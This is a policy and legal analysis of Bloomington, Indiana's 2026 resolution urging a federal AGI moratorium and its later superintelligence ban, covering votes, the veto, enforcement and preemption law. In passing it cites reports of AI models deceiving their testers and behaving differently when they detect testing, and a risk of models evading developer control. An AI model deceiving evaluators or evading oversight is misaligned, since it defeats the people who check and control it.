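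One error from 2023 did not reappear in 2026. Rollo had credited "researchers from Cornell University" with the claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI, but the researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, worked at Microsoft. Cornell runs the online archive where they posted their paper.

None of these mistakes defeats the case for concern, which rests on what Hinton, Yudkowsky and others have actually said. They would matter more if a congressional office assigned someone to check the request. A council with no AI specialists on its staff can offer little on this subject except a careful account of what specialists think, so that account should be accurate.

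### Whether anyone could guarantee safety

On a literal reading, nobody could meet the council's condition. Guaranteeing that AGI poses no extinction risk would require proving that a system which does not yet exist, or whose existence is at least disputed, will never cause extinction. Even for bridges and aircraft, engineers show only that the chance of failure is acceptably low.

The preamble cites evidence that developers do not know how their models work and that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If both are true, developers can't currently give a guarantee by inspecting or testing their models, and the requested moratorium would in practice be an indefinite ban.

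Rollo does not seem to have meant it that way, at least in 2023. He told Sgambelluri that experts thought alignment was achievable, and he told Sims that it would be very hard. The most charitable reading is that "guarantee" puts the burden of proof on the developers. Drug companies already have to show that a new drug is safe enough before they sell it, and nobody takes that to mean the drug can have no side effects. On this reading, the council was asking Congress to make AI companies prove safety first, and leaving Congress to decide what counts as proof. The 2023 staff memo supports this reading, and that would be a reasonable division of labor between a city council and a national legislature.

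The council's test still doesn't specify who would judge the proof or how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which the council cites, sets broad scientific consensus and strong public support as its conditions. Those conditions are also vague, but one can survey scientists and voters. The council instead chose a stricter test that is harder to apply.

People cannot learn from human extinction, so they should demand much stronger evidence of safety than they would for an ordinary product. But this doesn't require demanding zero risk. If Amodei's 25% estimate is anywhere near right, a moratorium that lasted until the risk fell below, say, one in a thousand would stop the same companies today and give them a target.

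The drawbacks of an indefinite ban depend on what it would cover. Fernandez had worried about research in health care and manufacturing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the council in 2026 that powerful AI tools under human control could still produce medical and scientific breakthroughs, so people need only give up the goal of replicating and exceeding all human capability. He may be right, but a moratorium would then need a workable way to distinguish a very capable tool from an AGI, which the resolution doesn't provide.

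### The June 2026 vote

Rollo, a member of the Bloomington Commission on Sustainability and Resilience, presented his text to that city advisory body the day before the council voted. The commission's *Minutes* (2026) list the presentation under topics that were not the subject of resolutions, and record no vote or discussion. The presentation suggests that Rollo was trying to build support before the council vote, but it is not evidence that the commission endorsed him. A search found no staff memo like the one from 2023.

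The resolution was the first piece of legislation on Bloomington City Council's *Common Council Agenda and Notice* (2026) for June 10. Rollo told his colleagues that AI safety experts had warned of an "intelligence explosion" that no one could control. He also said he had contacted the Luddy School, where researchers were working on AI for human betterment and safety. In 2023 he had admitted that he had not done so.

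This time the outside expert at the meeting, Aguirre, supported Rollo. In the part of his speech broadcast by the city's community television service (CATS, 2026), Aguirre argued that AI companies cannot stop themselves. He said those pursuing AGI want a large share of what he called the $50 trillion market for human labor, and their investors won't let them quit. He said companies pursue superintelligence for power, and each believes that if it doesn't build the technology, another will. He concluded that governments have to act at the federal and international level, and that a local resolution would add to the pressure on them. Aguirre runs the organization whose letters the council cites in its preamble, so he was not a neutral witness, though Rollo's opponents in 2023 also had interests of their own.

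A few residents also spoke, including Mark Haggerty, who said that AI was already effective in "eliminating democracy in this country", a different worry from extinction. Neither CATS nor Indiana Public Media mentioned anyone speaking against the resolution.

Bloomington City Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026) records a 9-0 vote to adopt the resolution and no amendment. The council next voted 5-4 to pass an ordinance closing part of Kirkwood Avenue, a downtown street, to cars for some of the year. The second vote was presumably closer because the street closure would have consequences for residents that council members would hear about.

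### Why the outcome changed

Turnover on the council is the best-documented change. Five of the nine members from July 2023 (Sandberg, Sgambelluri, Sims, Smith and Volan) had left, and Isak Nti Asare, Courtney Daily, Andy Ruff, Hopi Stosberg and Sydney Zulich had joined. The current members' terms run from January 2024 to the end of 2027 (Bloomington City Clerk, 2026). With Rollo, the five newcomers made six votes, enough to pass the resolution without any of the other three members.

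New members alone cannot explain the unanimous vote. Rosenbarger, who had refused to support the 2023 draft, voted for the 2026 one. Piedmont-Smith went from undecided to yes, and Flaherty, whose view in 2023 is unknown, also voted yes. The turnover had also removed Rollo's one firm ally, Sandberg. The official memorandum records only motions and votes, and the news reports do not quote Rosenbarger or Piedmont-Smith, so their reasons are unknown, though both had asked in 2023 for more time and conversation.

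Asare may have made a difference as council president. In 2023, while a candidate, he co-directed a program on cybersecurity and global policy at Indiana University, and he had earlier co-written a strategic plan for Stockton, California, on AI's role in the city's future. In March 2026, during a debate on police license-plate cameras, he said the deeper question was whether institutions were "prepared to govern technologies that will only become more powerful" (Indiana Public Media, *With residents opposing surveillance tools, Bloomington City Council seeks details from mayor*, 2026). The resolution's request for "shared democratic safeguards for emerging technologies" is consistent with those views. But Rollo is the only sponsor named in the resolution, and nothing on record connects Asare to its wording.

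The university's position in 2026 is harder to establish. In 2023 it objected by email and sent an official to the meeting. In 2026 the memorandum lists no university representative among the guests, and neither news report mentions an objection. Rollo said he had contacted the Luddy School but did not say what response he got. This does not show that the university had come to agree with him. That November, Indiana Public Media described the university's flagship campus as having "gone all-in on AI research". Administrators may have realized that a resolution was no threat to their funding, or decided that a public fight would be worse than the resolution. They may also have objected in private.

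Public concern had probably grown as well, although the evidence from Bloomington is thin. Aguirre told the council that pressure was building from "everyday people and communities", but as a campaigner Aguirre had an interest in saying so. The license-plate cameras had drawn protests in January and a crowd of critics in March, but those residents were worried about police surveillance and immigration enforcement. Their opposition shows that the council was used to hearing complaints about technology, but it isn't evidence that voters were asking the council to act on AGI.

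The new text may have won some votes, too. It cites Amodei's estimate and reports of models deceiving their testers, neither of which was in the 2023 draft, and it no longer depends on an agreed list of human values. But Volan's complaint about vagueness applies almost as much to the new text as to the first draft, because it still doesn't explain what a moratorium would forbid.

The most plausible explanation is that the 2024 turnover gave Rollo a majority he could win, and that the lack of organized local opposition made it easy for everyone else to join. A member who voted yes in 2023 would have gone against the city's largest institution and its economic development leaders on a few hours' notice. The records show no such conflict in 2026.

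### The mayor's approval and the clerk's copies

City Clerk Nicole Bolden presented the resolution to Mayor Kerry Thomson on June 16. Thomson apparently signed it, because the city's copy has a handwritten date on the line for the mayor's approval, though the day is hard to read. Five months later she announced a veto of Rollo's ordinance banning superintelligence.

The distribution list on the adopted text names everyone the council ordered Bolden to send copies to, from the Indiana General Assembly to the President, as well as several city offices. The outside recipients have no duty to reply or to put the matter on an agenda. The city's web page for the resolution shows the synopsis and the vote but no responses. This is only weak evidence that nobody answered, since a city would have little reason to post a form letter from a congressional office.

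The council called on other local governments to join Bloomington but did not tell the clerk to write to any of them, not even to neighboring counties or an association of Indiana cities. A council member elsewhere would have had to learn about the invitation from the news or from a campaigner such as Aguirre.

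## From resolution to ordinance: Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

In October 2026, four months after Bloomington's council asked Congress for a moratorium on developing AGI, Dave Rollo introduced a proposed city law, Ordinance 2026-29. All seven members present voted for it on November 4. On November 19, Mayor Kerry Thomson announced she would veto it.

A city can't plausibly order a company in California to stop training a model, so Rollo had to change his request. The ordinance prohibits distributing or deploying superintelligence in Bloomington, but doesn't address development.

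### What the ordinance prohibits

Peter Jensen, president of the advocacy group Safe AI Forever Institute, posted the main clause online, and the conservative opinion site RedState (2026) reprinted it. Under the clause, no person or corporation may "distribute or permit to be distributed" any superintelligence, or deploy one "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". The ban applies to any purpose, including medicine and research.

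According to Indiana Public Media, the ban covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and improving itself autonomously. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad gives a fuller definition in *Американский Блумингтон запретил сверхразумный искусственный интеллект* (2026), which summarizes a report in Indiana University's student paper. It defines a superintelligence as an algorithm that surpasses people at almost all mental tasks and can act autonomously. This includes rewriting its own code and working without constant human supervision on tasks that could affect infrastructure, financial markets or public safety.

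The city could fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day, seek a court order to stop it, or refer the case to the county prosecutor. The referral may not add much, since the prosecutor would presumably need to show that the violation was also a state crime. When Indianapolis passed a gun ordinance in 2023, it could provide for fines but not criminal charges because only the state legislature can change Indiana's criminal code, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *City-County Council approves proposals targeting gun violence*.

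The city would not have to enforce the ordinance. In a memo to his colleagues, Rollo wrote that the ordinance created no financial liability because one section "gives the city complete enforcement discretion". That is a fair answer to concerns about the budget, but the ban would cost the city nothing mainly because the city could ignore it. Enforcement discretion also wouldn't stop a company from suing the city.

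The ban was meant to be temporary. It would lapse 91 days after the Indiana General Assembly put a state system of AI safeguards in place, according to Vzglyad.

Even perfect enforcement would not protect Bloomington from the danger that worries Rollo. According to the ordinance's explanatory notes, quoted in Life.ru's *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта*, people could not control an AI much more intelligent than they are, and the AI would then decide their future. If so, a superintelligence running in another state would threaten Bloomington's residents whether or not they could log in to it. The ordinance's value against that threat therefore depends almost entirely on whether it persuades other governments to act.

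### Conflicting reports about users and repeal

News reports disagree about two provisions of the ordinance: fines for people who use a superintelligence, and a vote needed to repeal the ban.

According to RedState, the ban could be repealed only if scientists agreed with 99.9999 percent certainty that the technology was safe, and more than 95 percent of registered voters then voted yes. Repeal would therefore fail in any election with turnout of 95 percent or less, even if everyone who voted supported it. The site also argued that Indiana law does not let a city hold an election without the legislature's express permission.

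Indiana Public Media reported that the council had amended the ordinance to remove both the possible fines for users and the 95 percent requirement. A search did not find the enacted text, which would settle the matter, but this account is more likely to be right than RedState's. The station's reporters interviewed Rollo, who confirmed the part about users: "We're not going after the users." RedState may have relied on the draft that circulated before the amendments.

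Foreign coverage helps only a little. Life.ru also reported that the restrictions don't apply to ordinary users. Tin Tức's *Thành phố Mỹ đặt giới hạn đối với siêu trí tuệ*, a Vietnamese report, gives the same account of both amendments but draws on the same Indiana newsroom, so it is not independent confirmation. Vzglyad described a ban on using superintelligence through browsers and mobile apps, which could come from the October draft or be a loose description of how a company might distribute its product.

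The reports don't make clear whether the 99.9999 percent condition was kept. It corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so it at least gives developers a numerical threshold, unlike the guarantee of safety that the council asked for in June. But no one knows how to measure the risk from a superintelligence that precisely. The two repeal conditions look like much stricter versions of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 conditions of scientific consensus and public support.

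### The vote, the veto and a possible override

Two of the nine council members missed the November vote. All nine had voted for the resolution in June, so their absence is weak evidence that support had fallen.

Jensen thanked four people for expert testimony: Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who had also spoken for the resolution; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress; David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety; and Peter Berezin, an investment strategist at BCA Research. Jensen didn't report what each told the council. None of the news coverage mentions a witness against the ban. A critic might have made the council answer questions about enforcement before the mayor asked them.

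On November 6, Jensen announced "the first law in history to ban superintelligence". The announcement was premature, because under Indiana law an ordinance is adopted only once the presiding officer has signed it and the mayor has approved it or the council has passed it over her veto (Indiana General Assembly (2026) reprints the provision in a bill). The same rule covers resolutions, and Thomson had apparently signed the June resolution on the danger of advanced AI, but she was not willing to approve the ban.

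The mayor has ten days to sign or veto an ordinance, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *Carless Kirkwood passes council; mayor reviewing ordinance* (2026). Thomson's announcement came fifteen days after the vote, but the ten days presumably start when the city clerk delivers the text, a step that took six days in June.

The ban received seven votes, and overriding a veto takes six. A search of news from November found no report of an override vote. The council may not have had a chance to vote yet, because the last ordinance Thomson vetoed, to close part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars, came back to the council six weeks after it passed. The same interval would put a vote on the superintelligence ban in mid-December.

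The Kirkwood override failed 4-4 in July, with one member absent, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *City council fails to override mayor's veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026). An earlier council also failed to override Mayor John Hamilton's veto of an ordinance on stop signs, as IUSTV's *Bloomington City Council fails to override veto on stop sign ordinance* reported. Both ordinances had passed 5-4, so their supporters needed one more vote for an override. Supporters of the superintelligence ban need to keep only six of their seven votes.

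But members who vote for an ordinance don't always support overriding a veto of it. Rollo voted for the Kirkwood closure, then declined to support an override. He said in WFIU/WTIU News' *Kirkwood closure supporters won't pursue override after mayor's veto* (2026) that his vote was meant "to send a signal" that the city needed a collaborative approach. He might take the same view of the ban, which he also describes as a way to get others talking. According to Indiana Public Media, Thomson said she had spoken with Rollo, "appreciated his openness to revisions" and wanted to keep working on "clear, enforceable safeguards". This suggests that a rewritten ordinance is at least as likely as an override.

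### The fine and Rollo's case for hundreds of cities

A fine of $2,500 a day comes to $912,500 over a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a cautious figure for the largest AI companies, that is less than 0.01% of revenue, or about 48 minutes' worth.

Rollo told Indiana Public Media that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter, because his aim was for hundreds of cities to pass the same ban.

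The fines themselves would start to matter if that happened. If 500 cities each collected the maximum for a year, the total would be about $456 million, or 4.6 percent of the same company's revenue. The company would also have to work out which customers lived in those cities and how to block them from its service. Asking state legislatures or Congress to override the local bans would probably be cheaper. That would also push legislators to address the issue, though they might not decide it the way Rollo wants.

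Another Indiana city had already passed an ordinance it knew it could not enforce. In 2023, Indianapolis's council voted 18-5 for a gun ordinance although a 2011 state law barred the city from regulating guns. The council acknowledged this and wrote the ordinance to take effect only if the legislature changed the law. That was arguably more candid than Bloomington's approach, because the superintelligence ban would have taken effect as an ordinary law if Thomson had signed it, even though its author said the city couldn't currently enforce it.

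Indiana Public Media reported that the ban caused a "huge stir" among people who follow AI, and some critics of the technology praised Bloomington for acting where higher governments had not. Others called the vote "political theater". Fred Cate, the Indiana University law professor who called the ordinance pointless, said everyone he had sent articles about it to "laughed out loud". Rollo needs councils elsewhere to copy him, and this publicity could discourage them as easily as encourage them.

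### A resident using a model in another state

Cate and Thomson raised four practical problems: it is unclear what counts as a superintelligence, how the city would find one, whether it has the authority to act, and whether enforcement would require surveillance. In the most likely case, a Bloomington resident uses a browser to give a task to an AI model. The model runs in a data center in another state, the company that owns the model has no office in Indiana, and the only equipment in the city is the resident's laptop.

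#### Deciding what counts

Cate compared the ban to an ordinance that prohibits drugs that are "too strong" without defining the term. In the resident's case, someone would have to decide whether the model is a superintelligence. Rollo, who wrote the law, thinks AI has not crossed that threshold yet, but Indiana Public Media named Cate, a law professor, among the experts who think it already has. The two could therefore disagree about whether the resident's chatbot is legal.

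Rollo has also suggested a test based on how AI models are made rather than on whether the finished model outperforms people. He told Indiana Public Media that AI systems are doing more and more of the work of training AI, and that the threshold to avoid is the point when they do essentially all of it. Neither the resident nor the city could observe whether a company had reached that point.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their federal bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than Bloomington does. They include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that matched skilled people in many fields but did not surpass them would be illegal under their bill but legal in Bloomington. Such differences are also a problem for Rollo's plan, because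 hundreds of cities would have to ban the same thing to send one clear message.

Drug laws generally list the banned substances, so nobody has to decide at the scene whether something is too strong. A city could similarly ban any model that a state or federal agency had listed as dangerous. But an agency would first have to draw up the list, and a government that had done so would probably restrict the models itself.

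#### Finding a violation without watching residents

Thomson asked how the city would identify violations. RedState made a similar point about a police officer who notices the app on a business's computer. The officer couldn't tell whether the software behind it was illegal, and the council had not explained how the city would test the software or obtain it from a company in another state.

Detecting a violation would be easier than it sounds if the city targeted the developer, because it would not need to catch a resident using the system. A company selling a superintelligence would presumably advertise it, and a city employee in Bloomington could open an account and see whether the service worked. Proving what kind of system it was would still be hard.

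For the same reason, Thomson's worry about surveillance applies less to the amended ordinance than to the October draft. She said the potential need to monitor private digital activity was "especially troubling given our recent work to strengthen protections against government surveillance". Without fines for users, the city has little reason to find out who is using what, or to look at the resident's laptop.

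The worry remains, though, because the line between users and distributors is not always clear. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website is both using another company's model and offering it to customers. Indiana University encourages students and faculty to use ChatGPT. If the university gave them accounts, and the model behind ChatGPT one day met the definition, the university might be permitting distribution. To enforce the ban against organizations like these, the city would have to learn what they run on their own systems.

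#### Whether the city has authority

Rollo argued that Bloomington could set its own rules because no state or federal law covers AGI. This reasonably answers the claim that another law already overrides the city's, at least until the legislature passes one that does. Brackney reports in *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* that state law ended the city's earlier attempt to ban plastic shopping bags. Rollo's argument doesn't address the question in the resident's case, which is whether a city can penalize a company that has no staff, servers or property there.

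This matters most for the court order, the only remedy with much force. A company can pay a small daily fine and carry on, but it can't buy its way out of a court order like that. Rollo hoped local laws would also let individuals sue AI companies for harm. In either case, a court would first have to accept that it had jurisdiction over the company and that the city had the authority to make the rule.

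The council's amendment exempted users, which avoided most of the surveillance problem but made this objection harder to answer. The city's authority is strongest over users because they are in Bloomington, and it might not be able to enforce the ban against the leading developers, which are elsewhere.

### How the council banned license plate readers

Cate wanted the city to work on things it could realistically control. He asked whether it had a privacy ombudsman, rules for buying digital technology, and "strict policies that govern the cameras over the roads". The last point was a little unfair to the council, because it had voted to ban automated license plate readers three weeks before the superintelligence vote. These cameras record passing cars' plates so police can search for a vehicle later.

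That ban also began with a resolution. In February 2026, after the protests against the city's Flock Safety cameras, council president Isak Nti Asare circulated a draft that asked the police for details of the contract and declared the council's intent to develop an ordinance (Indiana Daily Student, 2026). So the council had an ordinance in mind before it passed the resolution. The June resolution on AI, by contrast, did not commit the council to a local law.

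On March 4, the council adopted a resolution whose title, as listed by the City of Bloomington, begins *A Resolution Establishing Immediate Transparency, Limits, And A Public Review Process*. The resolution gave the mayor's office and the police chief six weeks to explain who could see the data, how the city audited its use, who the city shared it with, and what the equipment cost. According to Indiana Public Media, it also paused any expansion of the program until that briefing.

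Thomson announced in April that the city had not renewed its Flock contract. The timing suggests that the resolution helped, but the protests had started before the resolution, and she may have made the same decision without a council vote.

The council passed Ordinance 2026-22 unanimously on October 14. It bans automated license plate readers and any surveillance camera whose footage could go to a third party, including a vendor or another government agency (WFIU/WTIU News, *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers*, 2026). Closed-circuit systems, such as those in city parks, remain legal. Police body cameras are also exempt, though council members argued about that exemption.

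Thomson very probably signed it. By November 1, the City of Bloomington had marked the ordinance "Adopted" on its list of legislation, which marks the Kirkwood ordinance "Vetoed". A search found no report of her signing it. When she announced her veto of the superintelligence ban, she mentioned "recent work" on government surveillance, which also fits with her having approved this ordinance.

The camera ban had opponents and involved a tradeoff. The police had said the cameras helped them solve crimes, including murders and rapes. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who co-sponsored the ordinance, called the possible effect on investigations "a concern" but said the police had many other tools. Members who voted for the superintelligence ban faced no comparable tradeoff, since the product they were banning arguably didn't exist.

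Even so, the plate reader ban was much easier to turn into a working law, mostly because the city was regulating itself. It knew where its cameras were and what it had agreed to pay for them. By October, it had removed 11 plate-reading cameras whose contract had ended. It still had contracts for four downtown security cameras and four mobile systems, which were in storage. The council didn't need power over Flock, because the city could stop being a customer.

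The resolution was also addressed to people who had to deal with the council. Thomson and her police chief had a deadline, and council members could have questioned them in public if they had ignored it. The June resolution on AI put no such pressure on Congress. It also could not have given the council the information it needed to write a workable local ban, because it asked Congress, not the city's lawyers and technical staff, to study the problem.

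The council's definitions still left room for dispute. Piedmont-Smith said the mayor's administration could try to keep the four downtown cameras by showing that they were not surveillance cameras under the ordinance, or that they were a closed-circuit system. She expected the city to remove them within 60 days if Thomson signed. But both sides can inspect the cameras and read the contract.

The council also accepted that its control had limits. The Indiana University Police Department and the Indiana State Police use plate readers too, and Piedmont-Smith said the ordinance does not affect either agency, so residents who drive past their cameras can still end up in a police database.

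## What a city or county may lawfully regulate

Mayor Kerry Thomson asked what authority Bloomington had to ban superintelligence. The answer depends on several bodies of law. Suppose a city bans deploying advanced AI models within its limits, then sues a company whose model runs in another state but reaches residents through their browsers. The judge would usually start with state law, asking whether the state gave the city this power and whether the legislature has since taken it away. Federal constitutional questions would come later, because judges avoid them when they can decide a case on other grounds.

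State law would probably allow a city to ban AI in Indiana, but almost certainly not in California. No court appears to have decided how the federal limits apply to such a ban.

### Indiana's grant of power

Indiana's Home Rule Act dates from 1980. The Indiana Code's *Home Rule* chapter abolishes the three parts of Dillon's rule and gives each local government "all other powers necessary or desirable in the conduct of its affairs". Judges must resolve any doubt about a power in the city's favor, so Bloomington doesn't need a statute that mentions AI. But when no statute sets a procedure for using a power, a city must set one by ordinance, so the council could not have imposed its ban by resolution.

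The Act's stated policy is to give local governments the powers they need "as to local affairs". A company would argue that nationwide access to an AI model isn't a local affair, and it could quote Dave Rollo, the ban's sponsor, who said he wanted to influence other governments. The city could reply that it regulates only what companies supply to people in Bloomington. The city probably has the better argument, because the Act favors it in cases of doubt.

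Territory is a harder problem because a city's jurisdiction ends at its boundaries unless a statute extends it, and the servers in this example are far outside them. Much depends on where deployment happens. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an AI safety law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which could describe an act at the company's offices or at the customer's desk. Bloomington's council chose wording that points to the customer's premises. Even so, a court order to block access for Bloomington customers would in practice require engineers in another state to act.

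Jurisdiction over an out-of-state AI company may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts already hear cases against distant sellers. In Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court (2021), the US Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in their home states, where it did extensive business, although it had first sold the cars elsewhere. An AI company that charges customers in Indiana would have trouble arguing that it has no connection with the state, though a developer that only posts a free model online would have a better argument.

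### What Indiana withholds from its cities

The Act also lists powers that local governments do not have. The current list, in the Indiana Code section *Powers specifically withheld*, affects a ban on AI in several ways. The legislature can make exceptions to some of these limits by statute.

| What a city may not do | Effect on a local AI ban |
|---|---|
| Fine more than $2,500 for a first violation or, in most cases, $7,500 for a later one | The fine is tiny for a large developer |
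| Imprison people for violating an ordinance | Nobody can go to jail under the ban |
| Penalize conduct that is already a state crime or infraction | The city loses its fine if the legislature makes the same conduct a crime |
| Regulate conduct that a state agency regulates | The ban could fall if Indiana creates an AI regulator |
| Impose duties on another political subdivision | The city can't order the county government to stop using a model |
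| Make the law for lawsuits between private persons | Residents get no new right to sue developers |
| Conduct an election | Voters can't decide whether to repeal the ban |

The section on withheld powers limits fines but does not define when a continuing violation becomes a second one. Bloomington's council set the fine for a continuing violation at up to $2,500 a day, which assumes that each day counts as a separate violation. If it does, the council could have set the fine at up to $7,500 a day from the second day, or about $2.7 million over a year. If a company's continued service counts as one violation, the company could owe at most $2,500.

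The limit on private lawsuits matters more, because Rollo hoped that local laws would let people sue AI companies for harm. An Indiana city can't create that right, so a resident who lost money because of an AI system would need a claim that state law already recognizes, such as negligence. The ordinance might still help, since Indiana courts can in some cases treat the violation of a safety ordinance as proof of negligence. But the resident would still have to show that the violation caused the loss and that the ordinance was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The second requirement would be hard to meet if the ordinance was about human extinction and the lawsuit was over a chatbot's bad financial advice.

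RedState objected to requiring a popular vote to repeal the ordinance, and the limit on elections supports that objection. The council reportedly removed the requirement. Even if it had stayed, a later council could probably have repealed the ordinance without a popular vote, since one council generally can't bind the next.

Rollo's ban in Bloomington would lapse 91 days after the legislature set up a state system of AI safeguards. This would concede little to the state if an agency ran the system and regulated the same conduct, because the city would probably lose its power anyway under the rule about state agencies, perhaps before the 91 days were up.

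### The same ban under Dillon's rule

Virginia is a standard example of a Dillon's rule state. In Arlington County v. White (2000), its supreme court held that Arlington could not extend health benefits to its employees' unmarried partners. State law let the county insure employees and their dependents, but the court found that the county had defined "dependents" too broadly.

A Virginia county would therefore have a hard time defending a ban on a remotely hosted AI model. A county attorney could cite the general power that Virginia law gives counties to protect residents' health and safety. But Virginia courts resolve reasonable doubts about a county's power against the county, and there are many reasons to doubt that it has power over a data center in another state. An Indiana judge could uphold the same ban after hearing the same arguments.

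### State laws that displace local AI rules

Home rule gives a city little protection once the state legislature decides to override it. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Home Rule*, Indiana has added many restrictions on home rule this century, following a national trend. Bloomington's abandoned ban on plastic shopping bags is an example. Then-mayor John Hamilton told Brackney that the state could be tempted "to make the city toe the line".

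California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, preempts any local ordinance or other local law specifically about the "regulation of frontier developers with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". The preemption applies to local laws adopted since January 1, 2025, so a city could not have avoided it by passing a law while the bill was pending. The rest of SB 53 mainly requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

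The clause's reach depends on two definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is close to the danger that worries Rollo.

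A California city that banned a superintelligence to prevent loss of control would therefore almost certainly lose in court. A judge would probably treat the ban as a rule about how a developer manages risk, since preventing deployment is the most drastic way to manage it, even if the city's lawyers argued that a ban on a product isn't such a rule. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants cities to regulate AI laboratories directly, because San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is better placed than almost any other city to inspect them.

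The clause leaves California cities some room to regulate. It covers rules for the companies that train the largest models, not rules for the shops and offices that use them. The word "specifically" also suggests that general ordinances remain valid, such as zoning rules that affect an AI company's building. No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet.

Illinois went further in 2026. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that the state senate passed makes regulating frontier AI models an "exclusive power and function of the State". Illinois's constitution lets the legislature withdraw a home-rule power by making it exclusive to the state. The enacted law preempts local AI regulation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The senate's wording covers regulation of the models themselves, regardless of who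 is being regulated, so an Illinois city might also be unable to forbid a local business from using one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

Illinois legislators seem to have considered how much authority to take from cities. An earlier version of Senate Bill 315 (2026) also barred home-rule cities from regulating AI disclosures in commercial messages to consumers. In May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to delete that restriction, and the home-rule section that the Senate passed does not include it. An Illinois city probably faces less legal risk if it requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot than if it bans the model behind the chatbot.

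The position in New York is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine lists local preemption among the features that Illinois added to the template it shares with California and New York, which suggests that New York's RAISE Act has no preemption clause. This is weak evidence, because the list implies the same about California, whose law does have one. Even without a clause, a company could argue that New York left no room for local rules when it passed a detailed law on the same companies and risks, and courts sometimes infer preemption from that sort of detail. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and requires 72-hour incident reports and confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments.

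### Federal preemption so far

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state or local AI rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that lawmakers and industry were still debating whether it should.

The Trump administration has tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these efforts, which began with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law can override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. According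 to The Standard, a separate order rules out mandatory licensing of new AI models before release.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that opposes these moves, argues that neither the President nor the FTC can override state laws in this way. Its argument about the President is strong, because an executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state law or a city ordinance. The FTC's power is more debatable. A federal agency can override local law with a regulation if Congress has authorized it to, but a policy statement is weaker than a regulation. Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's law might have settled some of this, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on them.

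The most advanced proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July bill covers only developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A flat ban on deployment doesn't clearly fall under any of these areas, and the bill also preserves rules for businesses and people who use AI.

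In November, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed a version more favorable to state and local governments. Her outline calls its approach "floor preemption", meaning that the bill would override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. Bloomington's ban would presumably survive, since a total prohibition is about as protective as a law can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, and that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The bill won't override any state or local law unless Congress passes it.

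The Supreme Court's decision in Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories (1985) suggests how judges would treat a local ban after Congress had acted. A Florida county had added its own requirements for blood plasma donors to the federal ones. The Court said that local ordinances get the same preemption analysis as state laws, and it upheld the county's rules because the federal requirements were only a minimum.

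The other case concerned a moratorium much like the one Bloomington's council requested from Congress. In 1976, California halted new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste. Federal law reserved radiation safety to the federal government, but the Court upheld the moratorium in Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission (1983) because it accepted that California's reason was economic, since plants without a disposal route might become very expensive. So the reasons a legislature gives can matter as much as the rule itself. If Congress ever reserves AI safety to the federal government, a city that justified its ban entirely by the risk of extinction will be in a weak position, though a council worried about local jobs or fraud might have a better chance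 of defending its ban.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states and cities may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, federal agencies have instructions to use this principle against state AI laws that create a "patchwork" of rules.

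Courts are strictest with laws that favor local businesses. In Dean Milk Co. v. City of Madison (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's ordinance that required milk sold as pasteurized to come from a plant within about five miles of the city center. A ban on all superintelligence would avoid this problem because it would treat a developer in Bloomington the same as one in California.

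The main test for laws that treat everyone alike comes from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona fruit. The Court struck down the order, which would have required the grower to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

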